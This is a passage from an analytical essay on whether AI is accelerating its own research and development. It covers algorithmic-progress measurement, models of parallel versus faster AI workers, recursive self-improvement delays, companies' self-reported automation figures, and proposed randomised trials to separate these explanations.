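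Rising computing power can therefore look like a stream of new ideas. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a company that trains the same improved kind of transformer with more computation each year. Its algorithms seem to improve by 63% a year if the reference is an LSTM, but they stay a constant two times as efficient if the reference is an ordinary transformer. Testing whether algorithmic progress is accelerating requires choosing a reference algorithm as well as a unit.

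This favours the research-investment view in one respect, because spending on computers seems to have produced much of the progress that forecasters attributed to new ideas. But the transformer also fits Ogburn's account of inventions, since it became far more valuable when combined with large amounts of computing power. Other improvements combined less well. Multiplying the individual gains that Gundlach and colleagues measured gives a 21.7-fold gain, but the improvements together produced only a 7.9-fold gain. A model of invention that assumes every component adds its full value would therefore overestimate progress in this case.

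The figures for large models are extrapolations from models with at most 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the estimated gap between the two designs' scaling rates by 25%, the two largest changes still accounted for most of the gain. They didn't test improvements in training data, and their study covers only the period up to 2023, before some newer training methods became common.

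If this pattern continues, progress on fixed hardware would slow as researchers ran out of improvements suited to that scale. Cunningham and colleagues point out that researchers may have found such algorithms because computing power was growing. If it stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small training runs, though nobody knows how many of those exist.

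Forethought argues that small experiments can be a good guide to large systems, noting that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth as much computation. That is good evidence that researchers can predict how a known method will scale. It is weaker evidence that they can discover new methods through small experiments, since a method that works very well in large systems might look mediocre, or even harmful, in a small test.

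### More AI workers or faster ones

More AI workers may not make up for what each one can't do. Standard growth models combine all research labour into one quantity, so enough parallel copies of a weaker system can replace a stronger one. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) notes that these models imply enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. According to Tadepalli, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used a model of this kind in 2025.

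Tadepalli instead separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from the amount of work it does per chip. With the values used in the paper, unlimited AI workers could raise research output at most about sixfold if AI can do half the tasks and people must do the rest, or about 370-fold if AI can do 90% of them. If AI can do every task, but the available chips can do only the work of 1,000 people, AI adds the equivalent of at most 1,000 researchers. Acceleration therefore requires both the share of tasks and the work per chip to increase fast enough.

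The work done per chip grew about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold, giving a return of 1.07, barely above the threshold of 1. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the longest tasks that AI completes half the time. Tadepalli uses these measurements to estimate the share of tasks AI can do. By this estimate, each doubling of that length lets AI take over about 60% of the remaining human work, and the return is 3.45. Both returns exceed 1 in 49% of simulations that allow for errors in the data.

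Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion. The more robust finding is that work per chip had the lower return in 80% of simulations. But the 60% figure depends on the lengths of 96 test tasks, and those tasks may not resemble work at an AI company. The model also leaves out computing power for experiments, so the bottleneck that Whitfill and Wu studied could prevent acceleration even when both conditions hold.

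It also doesn't separate the number of workers from their speed, so one AI worker at twice the speed counts the same as two. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland imagine an AI company with the same total computing power as today's companies but far fewer researchers and much less time. The more someone expects these limits to reduce progress, the more progress they should expect from a company with many fast AI researchers.

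Suppose a company has ten million chips for a year. Researchers who think 50 times as fast would experience that year as 50 years, but could run only as many experiments in that time as 200,000 chips would allow. At the other extreme, a slow company would get the same amount of computing from about 500 million chips in a single week. The comparison takes into account that computing limits how many experiments even fast researchers can run.

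The comparison changes both the number of researchers and the time available, so it can't show which matters more. It may also exaggerate the effect of speed, because a company suddenly limited to one week would be badly organised for it. If research had always been so short of time, people would already have automated more of their experiments.

One test suggests that more searching by the same AI system adds little after a while. METR tested AI agents on a public contest to speed up the training of a small language model. It estimated from interviews that human contributors' labour cost about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their progress roughly stopped once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. The test covered only one task, and the agents' results come from a single run.

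Faster workers would still have to wait for the next AI system before they benefited from their own discoveries. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models this delay. Suppose each improvement leads to 1.5 times as much further improvement one development cycle later, after allowing for harder problems. With a six-month cycle, the size of the improvements takes at least ten months to double, however much research the company does in between. With a three-month cycle, it takes at least five months.

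Burtsev also shows that an industry's progress can amplify itself even when no single company's does. Suppose that in each of two companies, an improvement leads to 0.7 times as much further improvement at the same company and 0.4 times as much at the other. Each company's gains would fade on their own because 0.7 is less than 1, but the two effects together total 1.1, so the gains grow. Sharing discoveries could therefore turn fading growth into accelerating growth without any change in the companies' staff or speed.

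### What the companies report

AI companies say that their systems already do much of their research work. The newest figures are all self-reports:

- Anthropic says that the lines of code each engineer added per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, and that Claude wrote more than 80% of its new code in May 2026.
- In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.
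- OpenAI reported the 100-fold rise in the share of research computing that it uses for AI coding.

Outsiders can't easily check these figures. Anthropic measured how much of its research AI has taken over by dividing the work into 378 kinds of task and weighting each by the staff time it takes. Tadepalli points out that the company published only the overall shares, not the list of tasks or their ratings.

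An increase in code also doesn't imply an equal increase in discoveries. AI makes it easier to write long programs and run minor experiments, and companies will do more of both even if few are very useful. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold productivity gain, half the increase in code per engineer. Cunningham and colleagues report that typical answers in METR's survey of technical workers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. Both surveys rely on people's estimates of how long their work would have taken without AI, and these may be badly wrong.

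Measured progress has been fast, but only some measures show it accelerating. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best score on its Capabilities Index had risen about 14 points a year since September 2024. Tripling algorithmic efficiency each year would account for about seven of those points. If research productivity had really quadrupled and λ were 0.5, algorithms should be improving twice as fast and the best score should be rising seven points a year faster, but Epoch AI's trend shows no such increase.

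This doesn't refute the companies' claims. The largest reported gains came in 2026, and new methods take time to reach a finished system. Problems may also have become harder, in which case progress would have slowed without AI's help. And Burtsev shows that feedback can become strong enough to sustain itself before any acceleration is visible.

METR's results show acceleration. The length of task that the best systems can complete doubled every 196 days between 2019 and 2025, but every 131 days from 2023 onward. However, much of this speed-up came before AI did a substantial part of AI research. Tadepalli uses an estimate that better algorithms caused only 46% of the growth in task length and more computing power caused the rest. Faster progress therefore does not by itself show that AI is speeding up its own development, because companies may have invested more.

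### Experiments that would separate the explanations

The best evidence would come from companies that randomly varied their own research inputs. Cunningham and colleagues propose giving teams random amounts of labour and computing power for experiments. Human labour would make this expensive, so they suggest using AI workers instead. An even cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both. Whitfill and Wu also plan randomised trials to find out how well labour can replace computing power.

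Such a trial could vary the speed of AI workers too. Suppose that many teams work on the same kind of problem for a month, and each receives one of these changes at random:

| Change | What it would measure |
|---|---|
| Twice as many AI workers | λ for AI workers |
| AI workers twice as fast | The value of cognitive speed, including any waiting |
| Twice the computing power for experiments | How far experiments limit progress |
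| Twice the workers and twice the computing power | Whether each makes the other more useful |
| Access to other teams' tools and results | The value of a larger component pool |

The most direct test of serial depth would give one team ten AI workers at normal speed and another a single AI worker at ten times that speed. Both teams could do the same total amount of thinking and the same number of experiments before the deadline. If the ten workers did just as well, λ would be close to 1 for that problem, and companies could rely on adding workers rather than making them faster. If the single fast worker did much better, either the research would depend on long chains of steps or the ten workers would be duplicating much of each other's work. Recording which ideas the ten workers repeated would help distinguish these two causes.

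If neither more workers nor faster ones helped much, but access to other teams' results did, that would support the component view. The shared results would have to be new to the team, and the researchers running the trial would have to stop teams from sharing them informally, or every team would soon have the same components. Teams would also need problems that they couldn't solve by copying a finished answer, because succeeding that way would show only that answers are useful.

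A company could measure the effect of capability on research by delaying a new AI system for a random half of its teams. If the new system scored four points higher on the Capabilities Index, it would have to raise research output by about 85% to meet the 15% threshold. How much each team reduced the computation needed to reach a fixed standard would be a better measure of output than lines of code. It would also help to test the improvements on larger models, since some might stop working and others might become more valuable.

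A one-month trial could measure λ and the immediate effect of speed, but not how quickly the remaining problems get harder. To measure that, the company would have to repeat the trial over several generations of AI systems and record how much research each further improvement took. It would also need to keep some teams on an old system for comparison, which few companies would want to do while competing to build the next system.
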